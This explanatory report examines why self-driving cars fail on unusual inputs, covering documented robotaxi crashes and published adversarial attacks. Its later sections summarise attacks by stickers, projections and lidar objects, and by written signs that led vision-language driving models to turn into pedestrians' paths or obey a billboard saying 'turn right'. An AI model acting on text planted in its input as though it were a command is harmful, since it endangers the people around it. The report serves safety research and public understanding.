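# Why small, unusual inputs disrupt self-driving cars, and how human drivers compare

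## What counts as a brittle failure in a self-driving car?

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to steer, accelerate and brake. When that hardware and software do the whole driving task within stated limits, and nobody has to watch the road, engineers call them an automated driving system (ADS). Cars with an ADS now carry paying passengers in several American cities. Waymo, the largest American operator and a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, has driven more than 200 million miles this way (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). Yet some self-driving cars have driven into things that a person would readily have stopped for, or have stopped for things that did not matter. Engineers call a system brittle when it works well in ordinary conditions but fails abruptly when some small detail is unusual.

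### A chain across a driveway

In May 2024 a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel turned left into a parking lot at Arizona State University in Tempe and hit a chain hanging at the entrance. Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, lists the time as 8:25 a.m., the weather as clear and the speed as 3 mph. The chain was damaged, and Waymo reported no injuries. Tracing how the car's system processes a chain helps explain how a car with many sensors can hit one in daylight.

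Waymo's cars carry cameras, which read signs and the colours of traffic lights; lidar, which measures three-dimensional shape by timing reflected laser pulses; and radar, which measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. A hanging chain is hard for all three to detect. For example, if a lidar's beams are 0.1 degrees apart, the gaps between them are about 5 cm wide at a distance of 30 m, so a chain 1 cm thick can hang between two beams. Because the chain sags, it will cross a few beams, but these produce only scattered points with nothing solid beneath them. Radar detects metal well but locates it imprecisely, and many systems give little weight to echoes from stationary objects, because guard rails, signposts and manhole covers produce so many. In a camera image, the chain is a thin line that looks much like a shadow or a seam of tar.

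Zoox (2026), Amazon's robotaxi company, divides the software that processes these data into localization, perception, prediction, planning and control, the traditional order. Localization finds the car's position, usually on a detailed stored map. Waymo treats its map as one more input, a kind of memory. If someone hangs a chain across a driveway after it has been mapped, the map still shows the driveway as open. NHTSA evidently had this problem in mind when it asked Waymo, in *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), how it handles traffic control devices that move after the initial mapping. NHTSA counted chains and gates among those devices where they control traffic on private property.

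Perception then turns the sensor data into a description of objects, lanes, signs and free space. It includes detection, which picks out objects in a single moment's data, and tracking, which links detections from one moment to the next. The system can miss the chain at either step. A detector trained on very few examples of chains may give it a low confidence score, and a tracker that requires several consistent detections may discard the chain if it is detected only intermittently.

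Prediction estimates where everything will go. Zoox's software usually forecasts about eight seconds ahead and updates its forecasts every tenth of a second, according to The Robot Report. Prediction adds little for a chain, which doesn't move, but it can go wrong when something that is normally still is moving. NHTSA's list of incidents includes a Waymo car that repeatedly left its lane while following a towed tree.

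The planner chooses the car's path and speed. It can mishandle the chain if it receives no information about it, or if the chain is mislabeled, say as a twig or a trailing leaf that a car may brush against. Control, the last step, turns the chosen path into steering and braking. It is the least likely cause of the failure in Tempe, since moderate braking stops a car from 3 mph in about 30 cm.

The public record does not show which step failed. Waymo later recalled its software (a recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect, which for these fleets usually means a software update) over 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes them to the way the system detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection", a description that covers everything from the lidar to the planner.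 In its *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024), NHTSA had asked for an account of the decision-making in each listed incident, with video and matching renderings of the planned paths and the predicted movements of other road users. An engineer would need such records to identify the step that failed.

### Separate parts or one network

The steps above describe a modular system, in which each part passes its results to the next. One advantage of this design is that engineers can check the list of objects after a crash to see whether the chain was on it. But if perception leaves something off the list, the planner gets no information about it. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts this loss of information among the basic limits of modular designs, along with overreliance on predefined rules and brittleness in ambiguous scenes.

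An end-to-end model replaces the series of separate parts with one trained network that maps sensor data to a path. The network doesn't have to either label a faint line in the image as an object or discard it, so weak evidence can still affect the steering. But if the car drives through the chain anyway, a purely end-to-end model has no list of detected objects to check for the missing chain. The fault lies somewhere in the network's millions or billions of numerical settings.

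Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as builders of end-to-end systems and describes Tesla's as camera-only. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, contrasts his company's network with the sensor-heavy, modular systems of most competitors. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at Waymo, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems did not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale it operates. He may be right, but neither the interview nor Waymo's accompanying post gives figures for the comparison. Axios also points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour the company with the longest head start.

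Waymo's system sits between the two types. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, and a second, a model trained on images and text, that interprets rare scenes. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning beside a physically clear lane, and the right move is to turn around. Both components feed a third, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. The components exchange embeddings, long lists of numbers that encode what a network has extracted from its input, and Waymo can train the components together as if they were one network. They also produce explicit representations of objects and road features, which let a separate validation layer check each proposed path.

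Zoox keeps its five functions separate and adds a collision checker that can veto the planned path (The Next Web, 2026). Such a checker can help with a chain only if the chain appears in the data it uses. Zoox's checker has its own perception and algorithms, so it may still stop the car for an object that the main system leaves out.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5, partly by who must catch the system's mistakes. Level 2 is driver assistance, in which the car steers and brakes while a person supervises and remains responsible. At level 3, the system drives under certain conditions, and a person must take over when prompted. A level 4 system does all the driving within set limits, without needing a person to take over. Level 5 would have no such limits. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only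 Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (2023) describes Waymo's system as level 4, with no human driver in the car or operating it remotely.

Tesla offers both supervised and unsupervised driving systems, which causes much confusion. It sells car owners Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which, according to a footnote in Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), requires active supervision and "does not make the vehicle autonomous". The same document lists a Robotaxi service without supervision in parts of Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, and one with a safety driver in the San Francisco Bay Area. Tesla has since opened public rides in Austin and Dallas in the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel or pedals, as Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports. Tesla aims to offer unsupervised driving to private owners in the second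 quarter of 2027, but only inside its Robotaxi zones, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*.

If a level 2 car heads for a chain, the driver will probably brake, so the failure doesn't cause a crash. In a driverless car, the same failure ends in a collision and a federal crash report. Crash counts from the two kinds of car therefore measure different things, even when their software is closely related.

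A level 4 system is designed to drive only within its operational design domain (ODD), which specifies the roads, weather, speeds and times it is meant for. According to Waymo's report on the Tempe crash, the car was within its ODD, so the system was designed to handle driving at the entrance to a campus parking lot on a sunny morning.

### The definition and its edges

A brittle failure is a large departure from the driving a scene requires, caused by a change in the scene that a competent human driver would ignore or handle easily. In Tempe, the chain changed what the car should have done, but the car drove as it would have on an open driveway.

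The definition uses a competent driver as its standard, and so does the regulator. NHTSA wrote to Waymo that several of the incidents involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". That is an expectation, and showing that human drivers meet it requires separate evidence.

Some other failures fall outside the definition. An ADS that misjudges a tight gap in merging traffic has made an ordinary error, one that people make daily in a situation that is hard for everyone. A dead sensor or a failed brake actuator is a hardware fault. Zoox handles hardware faults under ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, using redundant parts and tests in which engineers inject faults. A system can pass all of those tests and still drive into a chain while every part is working.

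Brittle failures are harder to distinguish from ordinary ones in severe conditions. Waymo recalled software that could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water, and NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall in a letter to the company. A recall report from Zoox (2026) concerns software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes. People drive into floods and smoke too, so it makes sense to judge each scene separately. Driving into water was a brittle failure if the water was in plain view and an attentive driver would have turned back, but not if the road would have looked merely wet to anyone.

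Many brittle failures begin with distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it encounters on the road, which neural networks handle badly. Driving keeps producing unfamiliar situations because it has a long tail, meaning very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. Suppose a thousand different oddities each occur once in a million miles, on average. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would encounter any particular one about once a century, but would encounter some oddity about ten times a year. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week would typically encounter all thousand every week.

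To show that the small change caused the failure, a tester has to run the scene with and without it, and the type of test affects the result. An open-loop test replays recorded data and compares the system's proposed path with a reference, such as what the human driver did. The recording stays the same whatever the system proposes. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it senses next. A car that brakes gently for a doubtful line arrives more slowly, collects more lidar points and may stop in time, which a replay cannot show. A closed-loop test can also show a small error growing, as when a slight drift puts the car at an angle its training never covered and each error leads to another.

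### Missed objects and needless reactions

Two distinctions help sort the cases: whether somebody caused the failure on purpose, and whether the car failed to react to something important or reacted to something unimportant. NHTSA made the second distinction when it asked Waymo about both failures to respond to traffic control devices and "false positive responses".

| | Failure to react | Needless reaction |
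|---|---|---|
| **Accidental cause** | A car drives into a chain at a parking-lot entrance | A car swerves out of its lane behind a towed tree |
| **Deliberate cause** | A car runs a stop sign that someone has altered to fool it | A car stays put because someone has set a traffic cone on its bonnet |

Deliberate cases include adversarial inputs, which are objects, markings or signals designed to make a model err, and cruder interference such as the cone. Cars encounter accidental hazards, such as chains and towed trees, at some rate per mile that a company can estimate. The rate of deliberate attacks depends on who wants to carry them out, and a trick that works once may work again on every car in the fleet until the software changes.

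A self-driving car that brakes hard for no reason endangers whoever is behind it. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after two incidents in which Zoox vehicles "unexpectedly braked suddenly" and other vehicles hit them from behind (quoted in Planetizen's *NHTSA Launches Investigations Into Two More Self-Driving Automakers*).

Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. A detector scores each candidate object, and the car reacts if the score is above a threshold. Real chains mostly score higher than harmless lines such as shadows and tar seams, but the ranges overlap, so a threshold that catches more chains also tends to flag more harmless lines. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car passes 10,000 harmless lines for every real chain. A threshold that catches 90% of chains and flags 1% of harmless lines causes 100 needless reactions per real chain. A lower threshold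 that catches 99% of chains and flags 3% of harmless lines cuts missed chains from 10% to 1% but raises needless reactions to 300.

The right threshold for braking depends on how bad each error is. If *p* is the probability that the line is a real obstacle, *M* the harm from hitting one and *N* the harm from a needless stop, braking is worthwhile when *p* × *M* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *N*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *N* / (*M* + *N*). If a collision is 50 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake at any probability above about 2%. Just above that threshold, about 50 of every 51 stops will be needless. A car that follows this rule will therefore stop needlessly fairly often, and if it never does, it is probably taking too many risks.

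Better sensors or a better-trained detector can reduce both missed chains and false alarms by pulling the scores of chains and shadows further apart. Adding a second checker with a veto reduces misses but increases false alarms. If two checkers each miss 10% of chains and have a 1% false alarm rate, and their errors are independent, together they miss only 1% of chains but their false alarm rate rises to almost 2%. Their errors are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because a chain that is hard for one checker to detect is likely to be hard for the other.

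## What deliberate small changes have fooled driving systems?

Since 2017, security researchers have altered signs, road surfaces and other objects to see whether driving systems make mistakes. They often report that an attack "succeeded", but they use the word for very different results. In some tests, a model on a desktop computer mislabeled an image. In others, a car's own perception system made the mistake, which testers usually read off the dashboard display. In a few, the car drove differently, which is the only one of these results that can hurt anyone. Most results from before 2025 apply to software that developers have since replaced, but researchers have repeated some of the tests on newer systems.

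### Stickers on stop signs

Trained networks rely partly on fine visual details that people ignore, so a change that looks trivial to a driver can alter a network's output. By 2017 researchers had shown this with printed images and classifiers, models that assign a single label to a picture. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, doubted that such changes would fool a moving car, which sees a sign from many distances. They photographed printed, altered stop signs from 0.5 m and 1.5 m and ran the photographs through YOLO, a detector, which has to find the sign in the scene as well as label it. With one type of alteration, YOLO found 29% of the altered signs at the shorter distance, against 65% of the unaltered ones. At the longer distance it found 27% and 28%, but this is weak evidence that distance defeats the alteration, because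 YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs. One set of altered signs was also more effective at the longer distance.

The best-known demonstration, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017), appeared the same month. The researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier they had trained themselves labeled it a 45 mph speed-limit sign in every stationary test, across 15 combinations of distance and angle, and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a phone mounted on a car moving at up to 20 mph.

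That largely answered the objection about distance, but the result is more limited than its fame suggests. The researchers had full access to the classifier's internal settings, and they cropped every image to the sign by hand. When they cropped less exactly, the rate fell to about 70%. A person drove the car carrying the phone, and the classifier had no control over steering or braking.

The cropping became the main point of dispute. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos that Eykholt's group had made. Both detected the stickered signs about as well as real ones. Lu's group pointed out that a detector never draws its box around a sign in quite the same place, so a pattern has to keep working when it is shifted and resized. They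 did not claim that detectors were immune, and within a year both groups had fooled one. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), from Eykholt's group, reports that stickers fooled YOLO in 85% of video frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors, at distances of up to 30 feet. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, found that they needed large, obvious changes to fool a detector. When they drove past three altered signs, Faster R-CNN detected two without trouble. It missed the third, which had the most extreme pattern, though poor contrast with a tree may have contributed.

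### Sign recognition in cars on sale

Those experiments used research models, but *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. In *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the security company McAfee reported that a 2016 Tesla misread an altered 35 mph sign as 85 mph and began to speed up under cruise control. The car used a camera system that Tesla had already stopped installing.

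In the broadest retest, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published methods, including Eykholt's, on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They chose the methods that seemed most likely to work on an unfamiliar system. Each method was meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the alterations on publicly available models.

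The attacks failed completely in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method. The other two combinations worked in all three runs, and both hid a stop sign from the same car, so the overall success rate of 6.7% understates how vulnerable that car was. In the original papers, the same methods succeeded 51.6% of the time on average when moved from one model to another.

Wang's group found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it disappears from view, which may explain some of the failures. The researchers showed each of four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still displayed the sign. A car with this kind of memory needs to recognise a stop sign only once as it approaches, so an attacker who wants to hide the sign has to fool the car at every moment when it might be recognised. If a car gets ten separate looks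 at a sign, and an alteration defeats each look with 90% probability, the chance of defeating all ten is only about 35%. When the researchers rescored earlier hiding attacks to account for memory, some with reported success rates of 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less. Memory makes fake signs more effective, because the car has to be fooled only once. A fake that fools the car on 20% of looks has an 89% chance of fooling it at least once in ten.

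Memory of earlier signs can't fully explain the results, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the car that twice missed a stop sign had it. A simpler possible explanation is that alterations designed using one model often fail on another.

The researchers also ran the tests at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park and judged success by the dashboard display, so they did not measure how any car would have driven. The cars were not driverless. A robotaxi with a detailed stored map can have a stop sign on the map before it detects the sign on the road.

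### Road stickers, projections and a painted wall

Tests on Teslas have shown clearer effects on how a whole car drives. Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported in *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) that a few small stickers on the road surface made a Model S steer into the lane for oncoming traffic while using Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. The demonstration took place under controlled conditions and did not establish a failure rate. Tesla replied that this was not a realistic concern because a driver could override Autopilot at any time. That argument does not apply to the cars Tesla now runs without a driver. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test on Tesla's current software.

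Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, used light instead. They projected flat images of people and signs, and tested a Tesla Model X and a Mobileye 630, an add-on camera that warns drivers of hazards. The Tesla slowed for a projected pedestrian. It also stopped for a stop sign that flashed in a billboard advertisement for less than half a second. A human driver would probably have missed the flash or ignored it. This fits Wang and colleagues' later findings about fake signs, since an attacker has many chances against a system that acts on a single brief detection.

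In those tests, driving systems mistook a flat picture for a solid object. Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer who makes science videos, tried the reverse in March 2025. In *Can You Fool a Self Driving Car?* he drove a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot at a foam wall painted to look like the road beyond it, and the car drove through it. A second car stopped, using a Luminar lidar that the paint did not affect.

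Critics objected that Rober had used Autopilot rather than the more advanced Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and that Luminar, which supplied the rival car, had an obvious interest in the outcome. Viewers also noticed that Autopilot switched off just before the impact, but this matters less than the argument over it suggested, because a car that had recognised the wall would have begun braking well before then. The objection about software was stronger, and Kyle Paul, a Tesla owner, tested it within days by building a similar wall. A Model Y with an older onboard computer, running Full Self-Driving, did not stop, and he had to brake. A Cybertruck with newer hardware and software did stop. These were a few runs by an enthusiast, but they suggest that the result depends on the hardware and software version, and that Rober's video is a poor guide to Tesla's newest cars. Painted walls are also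 very rare on real roads, although Fail2Drive, a simulator benchmark, now includes them along with altered stop signs.

### Lidar and combined sensors

Lidar records shape, so researchers have looked for shapes that lidar detectors miss. *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes a 3D-printed object that the lidar perception of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, missed in all 36 frames recorded from a moving car. Apollo missed even an ordinary box in 6 of 18 frames. The test did not cover how the car would have driven.

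An added object can also hide something much larger. Tu and colleagues, in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020), digitally placed an object on the roofs of cars in lidar scenes, which hid the cars from detectors about 80% of the time. They noted that people sometimes carry furniture or sports equipment on the roof, so a similar failure could happen without an attacker.

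Combining sensors, which many engineers had hoped would solve the problem, makes an attack harder because an object has to fool the camera and the lidar at the same moment. But it doesn't guarantee that at least one sensor will detect every object. Cao and colleagues, in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), designed objects that fooled both, with success rates above 90%. In simulation, a car running a complete driving system hit the object every time. They also printed objects and recorded them with real sensors, but they did not crash a real car. Combining sensors would still defeat a painted wall or a projected pedestrian if the system gave the lidar enough weight.

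It is unclear how far these lidar results apply to other equipment. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* that earlier experiments are hard to reproduce because their set-ups and hardware differ. They built a common test framework and transferred attacks from simulation to a physical lidar. The weakness is therefore not limited to simulators, but success rates from different papers are not comparable. Lidar research does not yet have an equivalent of Wang's test on four commercial cars.

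### Harmless objects that stop a car

A car can also fail when it perceives the scene correctly. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for harmless objects and road users that would make a planner stop or abandon a manoeuvre although its way was clear. Their tool, PlanFuzz, generated thousands of variations on ordinary traffic scenes and flagged any in which this happened. They ran it on three planners from Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system, and found nine faults, seven of which could stop the car permanently.

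In one simulation, a car running Autoware stopped on an empty road because two cardboard boxes stood outside its lane. It was still there half an hour later, and the researchers confirmed from the code that it would never have moved. A human driver would have slowed down a little and carried on, but Autoware's planner required a gap of 1.2 m between the car and any obstacle. With obstacles on both sides, a car slightly more than 2 m wide therefore needed about 4.4 m of free width, and even a US highway lane is typically only 3.6 m wide.

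At a four-way stop, where drivers take turns in order of arrival, Apollo also mistook bicycles parked beside the road for traffic that had arrived first, and waited for them to go. In a third case, a car following close behind kept Apollo from changing lanes.

Wan's group also tested the fault involving boxes with a real vehicle, using a cardboard box and a trash can. For safety, a person drove the car past the objects while it recorded sensor data, and the researchers then ran Autoware on the recording. The software detected both objects correctly, and its output in every frame was a decision to stop. It never controlled the car in this open-loop test, but such a consistent error leaves little doubt that the car would have stopped.

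Only one of the nine faults looked like a programming mistake. The others came from safety margins or cautious guesses about what other road users intended, so fixing them means giving up some caution. This is the same trade-off as the one between missed chains and false alarms discussed earlier, but in the planner rather than the detector. Apollo and Autoware have changed since 2022, and commercial robotaxi companies keep their planners private, so the nine faults are weak evidence about any particular car on the road today.

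Protesters in San Francisco also stopped commercial robotaxis with traffic cones. In July 2023, Safe Street Rebel, a group opposed to the expansion of robotaxi services, published videos of people placing cones on the bonnets of driverless cars. Each car turned on its hazard lights and stayed where it was until somebody removed the cone. The cars belonged to Waymo, which called the protest vandalism, and to Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed its robotaxi service.

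Staying put was defensible, because a car that drives off with something on its bonnet might injure the person who put it there. A human driver can deal with the problem easily, mainly by getting out and lifting the cone off. A driverless car has to wait for help, so a few people with cones can block a street. Putting cones on cars remains the clearest case of people deliberately immobilising driverless cars in public service, and it required no technical knowledge.

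### Written signs that misdirect driving models

Some driving systems, including Waymo's, use a model trained on both images and text. Such a model can read a sign it has never seen before, which is useful at roadworks. It may also follow words that aren't official traffic instructions.

*CHAI* (2025) describes an attack on DriveLM, a research method in which a model answers questions about a scene before choosing an action. The system, using a general-purpose GPT model to answer the questions, first chose to brake. After the researchers added a written sign to the scene, it chose to turn left, into the path of crossing pedestrians. The model still identified the pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signals, so better perception would not have prevented the error. Signs in Spanish and Chinese could also mislead the model.

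*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes tests in which a driving model received edited views of real street scenes from six cameras, along with an instruction from the user. The model turned right when told to drive ahead, because a billboard advertisement contained the words "turn right". It also obeyed an instruction to drive forward past a "Road Closed" sign. Training the model to disregard all written text would fix the first error but make the second more likely. The model has to work out who put up a sign and who it is meant for, which people usually do from the sign's shape, position and official style.

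No car in traffic acted on the model's decisions in these examples. A misleading sign would not necessarily change how a Waymo car drives, because other parts of the system besides the model that reads the sign help determine the car's path. No outside group appears to have published a test of Waymo's system with misleading signs.

### When a fooled detector changes the drive

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how often a detector's mistakes affect the car's driving. They printed altered stop signs from earlier studies and filmed them by a real road at distances from 45 m down to 4 m. They recorded how often several detectors found each sign and fed those rates into a simulated car with a tracker, planner and controls. The simulated car approached the sign ten times at each of three speeds: 25, 30 and 35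 mph.

The simulated car stopped correctly every time, even though the attacks had an average success rate of about 45% against the detector alone. That average covers five pairings of sign and detector, and the best pairing reached 71%.

One reason is that a tracker does not drop an object after a single miss. Apollo, for example, has used a setting that drops an object after six misses in a row. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 m to brake, and between 15 and 20 m from one altered sign, the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames. If the detector misses the other 10% at random, the probability that it misses any given six frames in a row is one in a million. At a 90% miss rate, the probability is 53%. Real misses tend to come in runs, so the odds will differ, but a moderate error rate in single frames can easily have no effect on the car.

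The alteration also accounts for only about five percentage points of the 71% figure. That figure is an average over all distances, and the detector, an old version of YOLO, could not find even an unaltered stop sign from more than 20 m away. Averaged in the same way, the study's measurements show that the detector missed the unaltered sign about 66% of the time.

Such attacks can still work. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the signs to account for how the whole car responds, violations rose by around 70 percentage points on average. Against a newer version of YOLO, the simulated car drove through the stop sign in every run at 35 mph, but in only 10% of runs at 25 mph, when it needed less room to brake. The researchers also simulated a pedestrian wearing a patterned T-shirt from an earlier study. The car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with a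 redesigned one. They give no matching figure for ordinary clothes, so some of those collisions may have happened simply because the detectors couldn't detect pedestrians from far enough away for the car's speed.

As of October 2026, investigators do not appear to have publicly traced any crash in traffic to an adversarial sign, road marking, projection or object. They could miss such a cause, since a sticker may be gone by the time anyone looks, and a crash report need not mention it. Few people may have tried, since someone who wanted to cause a crash could simply remove a stop sign, which would also endanger human drivers.

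## Which objects and road conditions have cars in public service failed to handle?

In the failures that companies and regulators have documented best, self-driving cars hit a pedestrian, a bus, a towed truck, a pole and a series of gates, and one drove into floodwater. Nobody was trying to fool the cars. In most of these cases, the sensors detected the object or hazard, but the software misjudged what it was, where it would go or how much it mattered.

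### A pedestrian whose category kept changing

In the worst and most thoroughly documented case, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber and published a second-by-second account of the crash.

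The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It first classified her as a vehicle, then over the next 4.4 seconds switched repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", its label for an unknown object.

These switches did so much damage because the software discarded an object's past positions whenever its category changed. It predicted movement by combining those positions with a goal typical of the category. For example, it normally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to keep going along that lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so without past positions the software treated them as stationary. A short run of positions would have shown that the woman was walking across the road, but the software kept starting again. It predicted either that she was standing still or that she was travelling along the next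 lane, and until the last 1.5 seconds neither prediction put her in the car's path.

Even if Uber's software had correctly classified the woman as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software's design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing. It could have predicted her path from her observed movement, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

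At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software detected an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it. Three tenths of a second later, it classified the object as a bicycle fully in the car's path, and there was no longer room to steer around it. The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres, and it relied on the operator to take over in an emergency. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

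Removing the pause alone would have helped little, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that a car that began braking 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit her at more than 30 mph under that limit, and in the low 20s under the looser limit that Uber adopted afterwards. The car had a better opportunity to stop 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was still 74 m away, since stopping from 45 mph under the original limits takes about 42 m.

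Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when it reclassifies the object. It also removed the one-second pause and allowed hard braking to make a crash less severe when the car can no longer avoid it. The Volvo's built-in emergency braking now stays on during automated driving. Uber had switched it off because the Volvo's radars used the same frequencies as Uber's, and because the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. When Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash, the software identified the pedestrian at 88 m and began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. That is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself, on a scene its engineers already knew. Uber also told investigators that false alarms had not increased, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

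The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and attributed several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the impact. The Tempe crash is therefore a brittle failure by the definition used here, even though the woman was crossing in the dark where drivers would not expect her.

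Uber had a smaller warning before the crash, when one of its test cars hit a bent bicycle-lane bollard that was leaning into its lane. This was one of 37 crashes and incidents that Uber's test cars had while driving themselves between September 2016 and the crash. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and the Uber car hit something in two.

### Vehicles that move in unusual ways

On March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus. The crash caused moderate damage to the car and no injuries, according to Claims Journal (2023). The car had relied on an assumption about something its sensors could no longer detect. This was nearly the opposite of the mistake in Tempe five years earlier, when the software discarded too much information.

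The bus was articulated, with a flexible joint between its two sections, and Cruise's software predicted the rear section's movement partly from the front's. Cruise, quoted by InsideEVs, said the error occurred only if the rear section completely hid the front and the bus then slowed down close to the car within a few seconds. The software could then wrongly predict that the hidden front was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it. In San Francisco, the car began to brake too late.

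A driver who sees the back of a bus getting closer has enough reason to brake, even without knowing anything about its front half. Cruise's software received the same evidence but gave it less weight than an outdated prediction.

Cruise (2023) traced the fault to a software release of January 12, 2023, ten weeks before the crash. Earlier versions did not have this weakness, so a system's past mileage may not reliably show how its current software will perform. Two days after the crash, Cruise had a fix on all the affected cars, which numbered 300 according to NHTSA (2023). Cruise reported no other collisions from the same cause and concluded that the scenario would not recur, but it did not have to demonstrate this publicly.

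Towing caused a similar problem for Waymo. In Phoenix in December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and sat at an angle across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck carried on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the two trucks pointed in different directions. It updated its cars by mid-January 2024 and filed its first recall in February, covering 444 vehicles.

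The second collision is more revealing than the first because two Waymo cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake for as long as the same scene remains on the road. If one person misjudges an odd load, the next driver will probably handle it correctly, because the two have different habits and pay attention to different things.

### Poles, chains and gates

On May 21, 2024, an unoccupied Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. Stationary objects ought to be easier to handle than moving ones, since the software has no movement to predict. Waymo recalled the software the next month. The recall covered 672 vehicles, according to *NHTSA Closes Waymo Investigation* (2025), a note from Husch Blackwell, a law firm that advises the industry.

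According to Waymo, the pole in the alley stood at road level, and the car's map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface. The perception software had detected the pole but had given it a low "damage score", an estimate of how much harm would come from hitting it. Without such an estimate, cars would stop for every plastic bag and overhanging twig, but the estimate for this pole was wrong. Under the braking rule set out earlier, a system that predicts no harm from a collision will not brake, no matter how confidently it has detected the object. Waymo changed how the software scores poles and added the missing road edge to the map.

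The May 2025 recall for collisions with chains and gates covered 1,212 vehicles. It is much less informative because Waymo left the field for the cause blank. Some of the 16 collisions may have resembled the one with the pole, while in others the car may have failed to detect the barrier.

Gates pose a further difficulty because they move. In February 2024, a Waymo car in Los Angeles approached an automatic gate as it was starting to close, and the gate's door caught the car's right side at 8 mph, according to Waymo's crash report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-7308*. To avoid the collision, the car had to both detect the gate and predict that the gap would be too small by the time it arrived. Human drivers sometimes get caught by closing gates too, so this collision is a weaker example of brittleness than driving into a chain.

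Waymo says its engineers had already identified the problem and were working on it when NHTSA began asking questions. They released the main fix on November 7, 2024, and it reached the whole fleet by December 26. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall the following May to meet its reporting obligations, but the recall didn't change the cars because they already had the fix. Waymo reported that the fix "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gave no figures. The last collision it listed happened on December 11, before the update had reached every car.

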